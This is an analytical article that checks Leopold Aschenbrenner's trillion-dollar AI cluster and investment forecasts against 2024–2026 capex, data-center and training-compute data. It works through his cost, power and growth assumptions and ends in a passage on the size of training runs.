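# Leopold Aschenbrenner's Trillion-Dollar Cluster Forecast

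## What the chapter predicted and how it reached its numbers

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI-focused hedge fund. His June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the work of a skilled professional) was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, that far more capable systems would follow quickly, and that the US government would be drawn into building them. The chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* opens the part of the series on the challenges this would bring. It covers the chips, data centers and electricity needed, and the money to pay for them.

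OpenAI had fired him two months earlier. He says it did so because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. He says the series draws on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and "SF-gossip". He also has a financial interest in AI. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* noted in 2024 that he was an AI investor and not a disinterested party. In November 2026, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* reported that his fund's stake in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was about $5 billion. The fund, also called Situational Awareness, lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year through September, according to the investor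 letter described in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026).

The chapter opens with forecasts of four different quantities, which are easy to mix up because three of them are round numbers of dollars:

- Total AI investment, the yearly worldwide spending on AI chips, data centers and their power, could pass $1 trillion a year by 2027.
- A single training cluster, meaning a set of connected chips able to train one model, would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028 and more than $1 trillion by 2030.
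- That 2030 cluster would need power equivalent to over 20% of US electricity production.
- A company such as Google or Microsoft might reach $100 billion of AI revenue by about 2026, measured as a run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year).

In his November 2026 letter, according to 凤凰网's *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), Aschenbrenner expects OpenAI and Anthropic together to pass a $1 trillion revenue run rate by the end of 2027. This is easy to confuse with his earlier forecast of $1 trillion of investment in the same year, but the two are separate.

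### The largest training cluster

Aschenbrenner measures growth in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2. In an earlier chapter of the series, he estimated that AI training compute was growing by roughly half an OOM a year. Here he extends that trend from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 to the end of the decade. His unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, which was the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024.

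| Year | Growth since GPT-4 | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 cluster | ~10,000 | ~$500 million | ~10 MW | 10,000 average homes |
| ~2024 | +1 OOM | ~100,000 | billions | ~100 MW | 100,000 homes |
| ~2026 | +2 OOMs | ~1 million | tens of billions | ~1 GW | Hoover Dam or a large nuclear reactor |
| ~2028 | +3 OOMs | ~10 million | hundreds of billions | ~10 GW | a small or medium US state |
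| ~2030 | +4 OOMs | ~100 million | over $1 trillion | ~100 GW | over 20% of US electricity production |

The first row is based on outside estimates, from the research firm SemiAnalysis and JP Morgan among others, that OpenAI used about 25,000 A100s, the chip before the H100. An H100 does the work of two to three A100s, so the row gives 10,000 H100-equivalents. The rows below it extend a trend of tenfold growth every two years, or 3.2-fold a year.

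The half-OOM trend describes training runs, measured in arithmetic operations, where a run is one use of a cluster to train one model. A run can grow because the cluster has more chips, because the run lasts longer, or because the chips are kept busier. Aschenbrenner attributes all of the growth to the size of the cluster without addressing the other two factors. If runs got longer, the same trend would require fewer chips than his table shows. He has kept to the trend itself, as the 2026 letter, in 凤凰网's summary, still puts the contribution of hardware at about threefold a year.

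The cost column uses the price of building the cluster. People often quote figures like $100 million for training GPT-4, which is what it would cost to rent the chips for the few months of the run. Aschenbrenner calls this a mistake because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for three months; somebody has to build it first. He adds that the developer needs the machines for much more than the final run, including earlier small experiments, failed runs, and other models.

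At Aschenbrenner's price of $1 per A100-hour, 25,000 chips cost about $55 million for three months but between $440 million and $660 million for two to three years, which is how he gets $500 million. He reaches the same figure a second way. Ten thousand H100s at about $25,000 each cost $250 million, and Nvidia's chips make up around half the cost of a cluster, with the rest going to the building, power, cooling, networking and staff. That brings the total to about $500 million, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

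That figure is enough to work the 2030 row through. One hundred million H100-equivalents at $50,000 each would cost $5 trillion. But chips get cheaper for the work they do, and he assumes that computing power per dollar improves by something like 35% a year. Over the six years from 2024 to 2030 that compounds to a factor of about 6:

$$\frac{100{,}000{,}000 \times \$50{,}000}{1.35^{6}} \approx \frac{\$5\ \text{trillion}}{6.05} \approx \$0.8\ \text{trillion}$$

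This is slightly less than the trillion dollars in the title. Aschenbrenner adds that data centers may become more expensive to build, because at this scale the owner has to pay for new power plants up front.

The 35% is the least well-supported number in the calculation, and it is hard to reconcile with the rest of his footnote. In that footnote, he reads data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, as showing that computing per dollar for the top chips grew less than tenfold over the past decade. That is under 26% a year, and he expects progress to slow if anything. At 26%, the cluster would cost about $1.25 trillion, and with no improvement it would cost the full $5 trillion. "Over $1 trillion" therefore fits his pessimistic reading of the hardware trend better than the 35% he used.

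An H100 draws 700 watts, and SemiAnalysis estimates about 1,400 watts once cooling, networking and storage are counted. Aschenbrenner allows for some efficiency gains and rounds to 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, so 100 million of them would draw 100 GW. Running continuously for a year (8,760 hours), they would use 876 terawatt-hours (TWh), just under 21% of total US production of about 4,250 TWh. At 1,400 watts each, they would use 29%.

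The comparison is with the electricity the United States was producing when he wrote. If production grows before 2030, the same cluster takes a smaller share of it. A breakthrough in efficiency, on the other hand, would not lower his forecast, because he would expect developers to spend the same power and get more computing out of it. (How the country could generate that much, mostly from natural gas in his plan, is a separate argument.)

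As evidence that the trend had already begun, Aschenbrenner cites Meta's purchase of 350,000 H100s, a 1 GW data center campus that Amazon had bought beside a nuclear plant, rumors of a 1 GW cluster in Kuwait, and press reports that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a $100 billion cluster for 2028. These examples are weaker evidence than they first appear. He notes in a footnote that only about 45,000 of Meta's chips were in its largest training clusters, and the other examples are one site and two unconfirmed plans.

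### Total AI investment

The largest cluster is only part of the spending. Several companies would be building giant clusters at once, and Aschenbrenner expects a large majority of chips to end up running finished models for users, which is called inference. So he makes a second table that covers the whole world.

| Year | Annual investment | AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Power, as share of US electricity production | Share of TSMC's current leading-edge output |
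|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | ~$150 billion | ~5–10 million | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| ~2026 | ~$500 billion | tens of millions | 5% | ~25% |
| ~2028 | ~$2 trillion | ~100 million | 20% | ~100% |
| ~2030 | ~$8 trillion | many hundreds of millions | 100% | four times current capacity |

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the world's advanced chips. Aschenbrenner started the 2024 row with Nvidia's data center sales, which were about to reach $25 billion a quarter, or $100 billion a year. He added other chipmakers' sales and the non-chip half of data center costs to get a range of $100 billion to $200 billion. He checked this against capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. He estimated that AI would raise big tech's combined capex by $50 billion to $100 billion in a year. The most important companies here are the hyperscalers,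 such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which run very large cloud data centers. Whether they can sustain this spending depends partly on their free cash flow, the cash from operations left after cash capex.

From that base, the figures in the table roughly double every year. The table has no row for the headline forecast of $1 trillion by 2027, which is double the $500 billion listed for 2026 and half the $2 trillion listed for 2028.

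Aschenbrenner has total AI investment growing twofold a year while the largest cluster grows 3.2-fold, because he expects a few leading labs to pull ahead and put a larger share of the world's chips into the single biggest cluster. His figures imply this rise in share, from 1 to 2% in 2024 (100,000 of the 5 to 10 million chips shipped) to 10% in 2028 (10 million of 100 million). Part of the gap also arises because the 3.2-fold rate measures computing power and the twofold rate measures dollars. With chips improving 35% a year, the cost of the largest cluster grows only about 2.3-fold. He doesn't base the twofold rate on a data series, but introduces it as a "best guess", followed by "let's say 2x/year". The $1 trillion and $8 trillion forecasts both depend on it. Over six years, growth of 1.7-fold a year instead of twofold would lower the 2030 figure from $8 trillion to $3.6 trillion.

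The power figure of 20% of US electricity production appears in both tables, but it refers to all AI chips in 2028 in one and a single cluster in 2030 in the other. The percentages for all AI chips compare worldwide power use with US production, although Aschenbrenner did not expect all of these chips to be in the United States. Each percentage also appears to cover only the chips shipped in that year. In the 2028 row, 100 million chips at 1 kilowatt each would use 100 GW, which is the whole 20% and leaves no power for chips from 2026 and 2027 that would still be running.

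### How firmly he held the numbers

Aschenbrenner labels both tables "rough back-of-the-envelope calculations". He says it would be well within the error bars if $1 trillion bought 4.5 orders of magnitude over GPT-4 instead of 4. That extra half an order of magnitude means about three times as much computing for the same money. He writes that investment "could be" above $1 trillion and that the trillion-dollar cluster "seems on the table".

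Elsewhere he writes without this caution. He says after the second table that "one way or another, this massive scaleup is happening," and in the opening summary that "we are headed to" the trillion-dollar cluster. Because his confidence varies, the fairest way to test the forecast is probably to check whether the figures in the tables are right to within a factor of two or three.

Aschenbrenner thought it "pretty likely" that AGI would need a cluster costing only about $100 billion, or less. The trillion-dollar cluster might be used to train and run superintelligence, or to reach AGI if that proved harder than he expected. AGI could therefore arrive on his schedule even if nobody builds a trillion-dollar cluster by 2030.

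The other concerns whether developers could spread one training run over many sites, say a hundred, instead of finding all the power in one place. He calls this a key uncertainty. The 2030 cluster would then be split into a hundred 1 GW sites, each the size of his 2026 cluster. The total electricity would be the same, but finding it would be much easier.

### The outside figures he cited

Aschenbrenner cites two other figures to show that his numbers were not just his own. The first comes from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. In December 2023 its chief executive, Lisa Su, forecast an AI chip market of more than $400 billion within four years, more than double the company's projection from that August, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Debuts Nvidia Chip Rival, Gives Eye-Popping Forecast* (2023). Wccftech's *AMD Nearly Triples 2027 AI Market Estimate* reports that AMD started from a market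 of $45 billion and assumed growth of 70% a year. Since chips are only a little over half of the spending, Aschenbrenner converts the $400 billion to over $700 billion of total investment in 2027, which he calls "pretty close to my numbers".

AMD's figure is fairly close to Aschenbrenner's for that one year, and it shows that a large company was giving its investors a forecast of similar size without appealing to AGI. But AMD sells the product, and its forecast had more than doubled in four months. It also assumed growth of 70% a year against his 100%, so the two forecasts diverge quickly after 2027. AMD later forecast $500 billion for 2028, with growth of 60% a year, as Zuhair reports in *AMD's CEO Lisa Su Believes AI Data Center Accelerator Market Will Scale*. That is roughly $900 billion of total spending under Aschenbrenner's conversion, less than half of the $2 trillion in his table.

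His second figure is the "up to $7T" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly trying to raise. Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking 'trillions' to boost chip manufacturing for AI* reported that the Wall Street Journal's sources had put the project's cost at $5 trillion to $7 trillion. OODA Loop's summary, *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars to Reshape Business of Chips*, said that Altman wanted to expand the world's capacity to make chips and to power AI, and that he was in talks with investors including the government of the United Arab Emirates. The sum baffled many observers. It was more than twice the market value of Microsoft, then the most valuable American company at $3.1 trillion, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are playing a game of one upmanship* (2024).

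Aschenbrenner replies that the sum Altman reportedly wanted looks less crazy "if you run the numbers", but those numbers are his own, so the report is not independent support for them. It does show that the head of a leading lab thought the world would need computing on this scale. Altman's plan was still in talks, with no money committed, and the sum was for a whole project, whereas the $8 trillion in Aschenbrenner's table is for 2030 alone. If each missing odd year in that table is filled in by doubling the previous year's figure, total investment from 2024 through 2030 comes to about $16 trillion, more than twice what Altman was said to want.

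A third outside figure in the chapter, from TSMC, counts against Aschenbrenner's forecast. The company, which would have to manufacture most of these chips, expected AI demand to grow by 50% a year. Aschenbrenner mentions this as a sign that TSMC had not yet grasped what was coming, and worries that it might not try to expand fast enough. Growth of 50% a year from his own 2024 base gives about $500 billion in 2027 and $1.7 trillion in 2030. His only argument against TSMC's estimate is the trend line itself.

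## Total AI investment: what counts, and how spending compares

By December 2026, more than two years of actual spending can be compared with Aschenbrenner's trend line. The comparison takes some care because nobody publishes the worldwide total for AI chips, data centers and power, which he thought could pass $1 trillion in 2027. The totals in the news cover either all the capex of four, five or nine large companies, or spending on all data centers, including those that do no AI work.

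### Why company capex and AI investment differ

Large companies rarely publish how much of their capex is for AI. Amazon's capex, for example, covers warehouses as well as data centers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that $51.1 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion capex in the third quarter of 2026, or 65%, went to its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). (Fitzgerald gives the share as over 73%, which doesn't match the two amounts.) AWS also runs ordinary websites and databases, so AI's share of Amazon's capex was probably lower still. Alphabet, by contrast, told investors that the "vast majority" of its $51.4 billion capex went into technical infrastructure to support AI.

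Counting only the biggest companies leaves out a lot of AI spending. Most company totals omit neoclouds (smaller firms such as CoreWeave that specialize in renting out AI chips), Tesla, the AI labs' own data centers and government projects. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft could make up only about half of the world's data center capex, according to the market research firm Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030* (2026).

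Capex figures can also leave out spending on leased data centers. Meta owns 20% of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and it will start paying rent on them in 2028 and 2029. Its partners are now investing the other 80%, about $33 billion, which Meta's capex doesn't include. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* explains that some companies include finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases, in the capex they announce, while others don't. For consistency, Epoch AI used the companies' financial filings to add new finance leases to cash spending. By that count, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent nearly $500 billion in 2025. The research firm TrendForce tracks nine companies, including all five of these, yet its growth figures imply a smaller total for the same year, about $465 billion,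 most likely because it leaves out some of the leases.

It is also easy to count the same chip twice, once as Nvidia's sale and again as its buyer's capex. The five largest cloud companies spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the June quarter of 2026, and Nvidia's revenue from hyperscalers was $48.7 billion, equal to 26.8% of that spending, according to Chen (2026), in *Chart*. Adding the two numbers would overstate the spending by more than a quarter. Aschenbrenner avoided this mistake by using company capex only to check his estimate from chip sales. Rented capacity can also be counted twice. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex guidance by $5 billion because of delays in "third party capacity deliveries", which suggests that its capex includes equipment other firms install. Those firms may also report that equipment as capex.

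### Spending through 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. By Fitzgerald's figures, that compares with about $250 billion in the whole of 2024. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and their guidance for the full year adds up to $720–740 billion:

- Amazon: about $220 billion, in cash capex, whereas its quarterly figure above includes finance leases
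- Alphabet: $195–205 billion
- Microsoft: $170 billion
- Meta: $135–145 billion

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports the same guidance for Amazon and Microsoft. To reach these totals, the four companies need to spend about as much in the final quarter as in the record third quarter.

TrendForce's nine companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle in the US, and ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu in China. In October, TrendForce forecast that they would spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). The five US companies made up nearly 90% of the total in its August forecast, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Dell'Oro Group's count is the broadest because it covers all types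 of data centers and owners, including telecom operators and ordinary businesses. Dell'Oro expects spending of more than $1 trillion in 2026, according to Converge Digest's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

Three other estimates try to isolate AI spending. The research firm IDC, in *AI Infrastructure Spending Holds Near $90 Billion in Q1 2026* (2026), forecasts $497 billion of AI infrastructure spending in 2026. First-quarter spending was only $89.7 billion, so the other three quarters would have to average about $136 billion. TrendForce puts the value of AI servers at $479 billion. Goldman Sachs's *Tracking Trillions* (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026) comes closest to Aschenbrenner's definition and estimates $765 billion for AI computing, data centers and power together.

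| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aschenbrenner: AI chips, data centers and power** | ~$150 billion | ~$300 billion (by doubling) | ~$500 billion | over $1 trillion |
| AI computing, data centers and power (Lee and Greenbaum) | – | – | $765 billion (scenario) | – |
| AI infrastructure (IDC) | – | – | $497 billion (forecast) | – |
| AI servers (TrendForce, in EconoTimes) | – | – | $479 billion (forecast) | ~$920 billion (forecast) |
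| Four companies, all capex (Fitzgerald; 2025 from Epoch AI) | ~$250 billion (spent) | under $500 billion (spent) | $720–740 billion (guided) | no figure yet |
| Nine companies, all capex (TrendForce, in EconoTimes) | – | ~$465 billion (implied) | $957 billion (forecast) | over $1.5 trillion (forecast) |
| All data centers (Converge Digest) | – | – | over $1 trillion (forecast) | – |

Spending in 2026 is above Aschenbrenner's $500 billion on every measure in the table except the IDC and AI server figures, which are just under it. But those two mostly cover equipment, while his number also includes buildings and power. Alphabet says about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went to servers and networking, and 35% to data centers. If the same split held everywhere, $479 billion of AI servers would imply around $740 billion in total spending, close to Goldman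 Sachs's estimate. His figure for 2026 therefore looks about a third too low, but well within a factor of two.

The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four could spend a combined $1 trillion, which would require growth of about 37%. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports research by S&P Global Ratings on six companies, the same four plus Oracle and SpaceX. Alphabet has also committed to $924 billion of future purchases, though these run over several years and include energy and inventory as well as equipment.

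If TrendForce is right about 2027, Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion is probably too low as well. AI servers alone would account for about $920 billion, so buildings and power plants worldwide would need to add only $80 billion for the total to reach $1 trillion. Spending would probably have to fall well short of what the companies now indicate for the total to stay below that.

### How much of the rise is higher prices

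These comparisons are all in dollars, while Aschenbrenner's argument is about computing power. Spending has become a poorer measure of computing power in 2026 because parts have become much more expensive. TrendForce raised its forecast of the nine companies' spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60% because complete servers would cost more, shortages were pushing up component prices, and some suppliers wanted to be paid in advance. It did not cite the companies installing more machines as a reason. Prepayment moves spending to an earlier year without adding any computing power.

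TrendForce's server forecast allows a rough split between price and quantity. It expects the value of AI servers to rise from $479 billion to $920 billion in 2027, and the number shipped to rise by almost 36%. The average value of a server therefore goes up by about 41%:

$$\frac{920/479}{1.36} \approx \frac{1.92}{1.36} \approx 1.41$$

Part of that 41% is real improvement, since the new rack-sized systems do more work than the ones they replace. TrendForce attributes the higher prices mainly to shortages, especially of memory chips. Gartner (2026) forecast in April that the price of DRAM, the main type of working memory, would rise 125% in 2026. In *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026), TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's capex outlook, then $190 billion, to more expensive components.

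TrendForce's most dramatic estimate is harder to believe. In August, its *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) projected that memory would take 47% of cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027. At the time, TrendForce expected total capex to grow by 50% in 2027. If 2026 capex is 100, spending on memory would rise from 47 to 102 and spending on everything else would fall from 53 to 48. A 68% share is also more than the 65% of capex that Alphabet now spends on all its servers and networking equipment, including memory. Memory's share is probably rising, but 68% looks too high unless the companies are stockpiling.

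Lee and Greenbaum expect memory prices to matter less in the long run, because manufacturers will add capacity and prices will come back down. Lower prices would make Aschenbrenner's forecast of computing power more likely to come true and his forecast of spending less likely, at least if buyers didn't use the savings to order more machines.

The chip quantity in the 2026 row of his table still looks reasonably accurate. He expected chipmakers to ship tens of millions of H100-equivalents that year, and Dell'Oro Group expected "well over" 10 million high-end AI chips. Aschenbrenner counted each chip of the generation after the H100 as at least two H100s, so 10 million such chips would already be 20 million H100-equivalents. His range is wide enough to be easy to hit, but the comparison does show that the extra dollars are not all inflation.

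### From 2027 to 2030

Starting from $1.5 trillion in 2027, Aschenbrenner's $2 trillion for 2028 needs growth of only 33%. His $8 trillion for 2030 needs about 75% a year for three years:

$$\left(\frac{\$8\ \text{trillion}}{\$1.5\ \text{trillion}}\right)^{1/3} \approx 1.75$$

Even that is generous, because TrendForce's $1.5 trillion figure covers all capex by nine companies, and some of that spending is not for AI.

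No long-range projection comes close to this path. Dell'Oro Group expects all data center capex to pass $3 trillion by 2030, or growth of roughly 30% a year from 2026. S&P generally assumes in its models that capex growth will slow from 2028. Goldman Sachs's baseline has AI capex rising from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16% a year. Its six-year total is $7.6 trillion, less than the figure for 2030 alone in Aschenbrenner's table.

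Lee and Greenbaum derived the Goldman Sachs baseline from Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data center revenue as of March 3, 2026, so it is not itself a forecast of demand. They assumed that Nvidia receives 75% of all spending on AI computing, which gave them total spending on chips and servers. They converted that total into a number of chips at $80,500 each, with 3,000 watts per chip and another 20% for cooling and other overheads. Then they added $15 million per megawatt for data centers and $2,500 per kilowatt for new power plants. Each chip therefore needs roughly $50,000 of data center construction and $9,000 of power supply, so chips and servers make up a little under 60% of total spending, close to Aschenbrenner's assumption of about half.

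The two differ on growth. Goldman Sachs bases its path on the Nvidia sales that stock analysts expected, and for 2031, which the analysts' forecasts don't cover, it assumes that computing spending grows 5%. Lee and Greenbaum describe the exercise as a way of testing assumptions. The assumption that matters most is how long chips last. If companies replace them after four years instead of six, the total rises by hundreds of billions of dollars, though that is still small compared with the gap to $8 trillion a year.

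The best reason to doubt these projections is that similar ones have been far too low. In February 2025, Dell'Oro Group expected data center capex to pass $1 trillion by 2029 (*Data Center Capex to Surpass $1 Trillion by 2029*). It now expects that to happen in 2026. Its forecast for 2030 has nearly doubled since early this year, when it was $1.7 trillion (Business Journal Daily, *AI Boom Will Drive Data Center Capital Expenditures to $1.7T by 2030*). TrendForce first forecast that eight companies would spend just over $520 billion in 2026 (*CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026*, 2025). Its forecast had risen to $830 billion for nine companies by May, and to $957 billion by October.

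Some of these increases reflect higher component prices, and forecasts that have been too low for two years could still prove too high over the next four. But even if Dell'Oro Group's 2030 forecast nearly doubled again, it would still be below $8 trillion. Aschenbrenner's 2028 figure is achievable under current plans. His 2030 figure requires spending to grow faster for three years than TrendForce expects it to grow in 2027, and from a much larger base.

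### Share of GDP and the historical precedents

Aschenbrenner acknowledged that $1 trillion a year sounded outrageous, and responded by comparing it with earlier building booms. He put it at about 3% of GDP. That figure divides worldwide spending by US GDP alone, which was about $28 trillion based on his other conversions. The world economy is roughly four times as large, so $1 trillion is less than 1% of world output. Comparing the spending with US GDP makes sense because most of the money comes from US companies, but some of their data centers are abroad and some of the spending is Chinese.

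By Aschenbrenner's measure, the nine companies' $957 billion in 2026 comes to 3.4% of US GDP, and $1.5 trillion in 2027 would be 5.4%. The $8 trillion he forecast for 2030 would be 29%. Even if US GDP grew 5% a year in dollar terms until then, $8 trillion would be over a fifth of it.

The precedents in *Situational Awareness* fit the 2027 figure much better than the 2030 one:

- The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each peaked at 0.4% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year today. AI spending passed that level in 2024.
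- Telecom companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars between 1996 and 2001 to build out the internet. The four largest AI spenders will match that in about 16 months at their 2026 rate.
- Private investment in British railways from 1841 to 1850 added up to about 40% of a year's British GDP. Aschenbrenner converts this to $11 trillion over a decade for the United States, or $1.1 trillion a year.

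The railways are therefore a good match for $1 trillion a year, if the United States kept it up for a decade. But Aschenbrenner's path adds up to about $16 trillion in the seven years to 2030, with half of it in the last year. He has to compare spending on that scale with wartime borrowing and with investment in China, which has exceeded 40% of GDP for two decades. China's figure covers the whole economy, including housing, roads and factories. In a footnote he suggests that $10 trillion a year or more becomes plausible if AGI speeds up economic growth. The later rows thus depend on AGI arriving first and paying for them, so someone who doubts his AGI timeline has little reason to accept the $8 trillion for 2030.

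The precedents for the 2027 figure show that a country can spend this much, which is all Aschenbrenner claims for them, but they are weak evidence of whether investors will get their money back. Governments funded Apollo and the Manhattan Project without seeking a profit. The railways and the telecom networks had private investors, many of whom did badly. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s, and the telecom boom ended in a crash that bankrupted WorldCom and Global Crossing.

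The tracks and cables stayed useful for decades afterward, often under new owners. AI equipment wears out or becomes obsolete much sooner. Alphabet spends about 65% of its infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years. Its investors therefore have far less time to wait for demand to catch up.

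## The largest training cluster and its electricity

Worldwide spending is a poor guide to the size of the largest cluster, because companies divide the money among many sites. News about giant clusters also mixes up several different things:

- A single-site cluster has all its connected chips in one place.
- A campus is a group of neighboring buildings. Epoch AI treats buildings within about 10 km of each other as one data center, whether or not a network joins them.
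- A program is a spending plan that covers many places, such as Stargate, the $500 billion plan that OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025. Amazon's Project Rainier covers three states, as Albergotti (2025), in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*, reported.
- A training run may use all of a cluster's chips or only some of them.

Aschenbrenner's table forecasts clusters that can train one model, and the closest thing anyone measures is a single data center. Stargate's $500 billion is not evidence of a $500 billion cluster, because the project is spread across several sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI listed eight, seven in the United States and one in the United Arab Emirates, and had found working AI chips at only one, in Abilene, Texas. That site needs about $32 billion of construction and equipment, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know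 about AI data centers*.

### The 2026 row

SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX, owns Colossus 2 in Memphis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates the site's size in August 2026, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates the size of an Amazon site in Indiana in October. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects the size of a site Meta is still building in Louisiana. The power figures for these sites cover only computing hardware, while Aschenbrenner's also include cooling.

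| | H100-equivalents | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Aschenbrenner, ~2026** | ~1 million | ~1 GW | tens of billions |
| Colossus 2, operating | 1.11 million | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| New Carlisle, operating | 0.82 million | 1,037 MW | $39.3 billion |
| **Aschenbrenner, ~2028** | ~10 million | ~10 GW | hundreds of billions |
| New Carlisle, early 2028 (projected) | 1.75 million | 1,925 MW | $72.9 billion |
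| Hyperion, late 2029 (projected) | 5.24 million | 2,064 MW | $78.2 billion |

The 2026 row is right about chips, power and cost. Epoch AI bases its estimates mostly on satellite images, permits and company filings. About 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the forecast matches them well even allowing for error. Which site is largest depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put New Carlisle first in November, but Colossus 2 has more computing power. An undated Epoch AI directory lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which would put it first on both measures.

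The growth rate also matches Aschenbrenner's forecast. Cottier (2026) reports in *Largest AI Data Center* that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is a factor of 3.3 a year, compared with the 3.2 Aschenbrenner forecast.

Colossus 2 cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Measured from Aschenbrenner's starting point of $50,000 in 2024, computing per dollar improved by about 25% a year, much closer to his pessimistic reading of the hardware trend than to the 35% he used. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's own chips, cost about $48,000 per H100-equivalent.

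However, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2. The cluster is the predicted size, but its existence is weaker evidence that any one developer has a million H100-equivalents for training a single model.

### The 2028 row

The largest site that Epoch AI tracks by planned power is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2,263 MW in 2028, less than a quarter of Aschenbrenner's 10 GW. Projected computing power is closer to his forecast. In June, Epoch AI projected that Hyperion would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2028, a little over a third of his 10 million. If the record for computing power kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6.6 million by then, so current construction plans imply a slowdown.

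Meta's announcements about Hyperion have run far ahead of construction, which was still under way in late November. Meta first described a 2 GW campus by the end of the decade and later talked of 5 GW "over time", according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta’s Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* gives a projected cost of more than $200 billion. Epoch AI projects $78.2 billion for 2 GW, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, 5 GW would cost $190 billion, so the two projections are compatible but describe campuses of different sizes.

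A site that nobody has announced yet could still be running by 2028. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents there by June 2026, 16 months later. But a new site would need ten times the power of Colossus 2 to match the table's figure for 2028.

An early alternative forecast for 2030 now looks too low. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated from past growth that a leading system in June 2030 would have 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW of power, less than a tenth of Aschenbrenner's 100 GW. It started from the first Colossus, at $7 billion and 300 MW in March 2025. Its growth rates imply about $17 billion and 750 MW by August 2026, but Colossus 2 was already well past both. The largest cluster has so far been closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast, although the plans for 2028 fall between the two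 forecasts.

### Have training runs grown as fast?

Aschenbrenner derived his cluster sizes from growth in training runs. GPT-4's run used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and growth of half an order of magnitude a year from August 2022 gives about 4 × 10²⁶ by February 2025 and 2 × 10²⁷ by August 2026. The February 2025 figure was almost exactly right. Grok 3, which xAI released that month, used around 4 × 10²⁶ operations, according to *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025).

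On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. That is less than a twentieth of what Aschenbrenner's trend implies. At 40% of its peak 8-bit speed, Colossus 2 could do 10²⁶ operations in about 32 hours.

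The LessWrong user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Another lab may also have done a training run on the scale of the trend.

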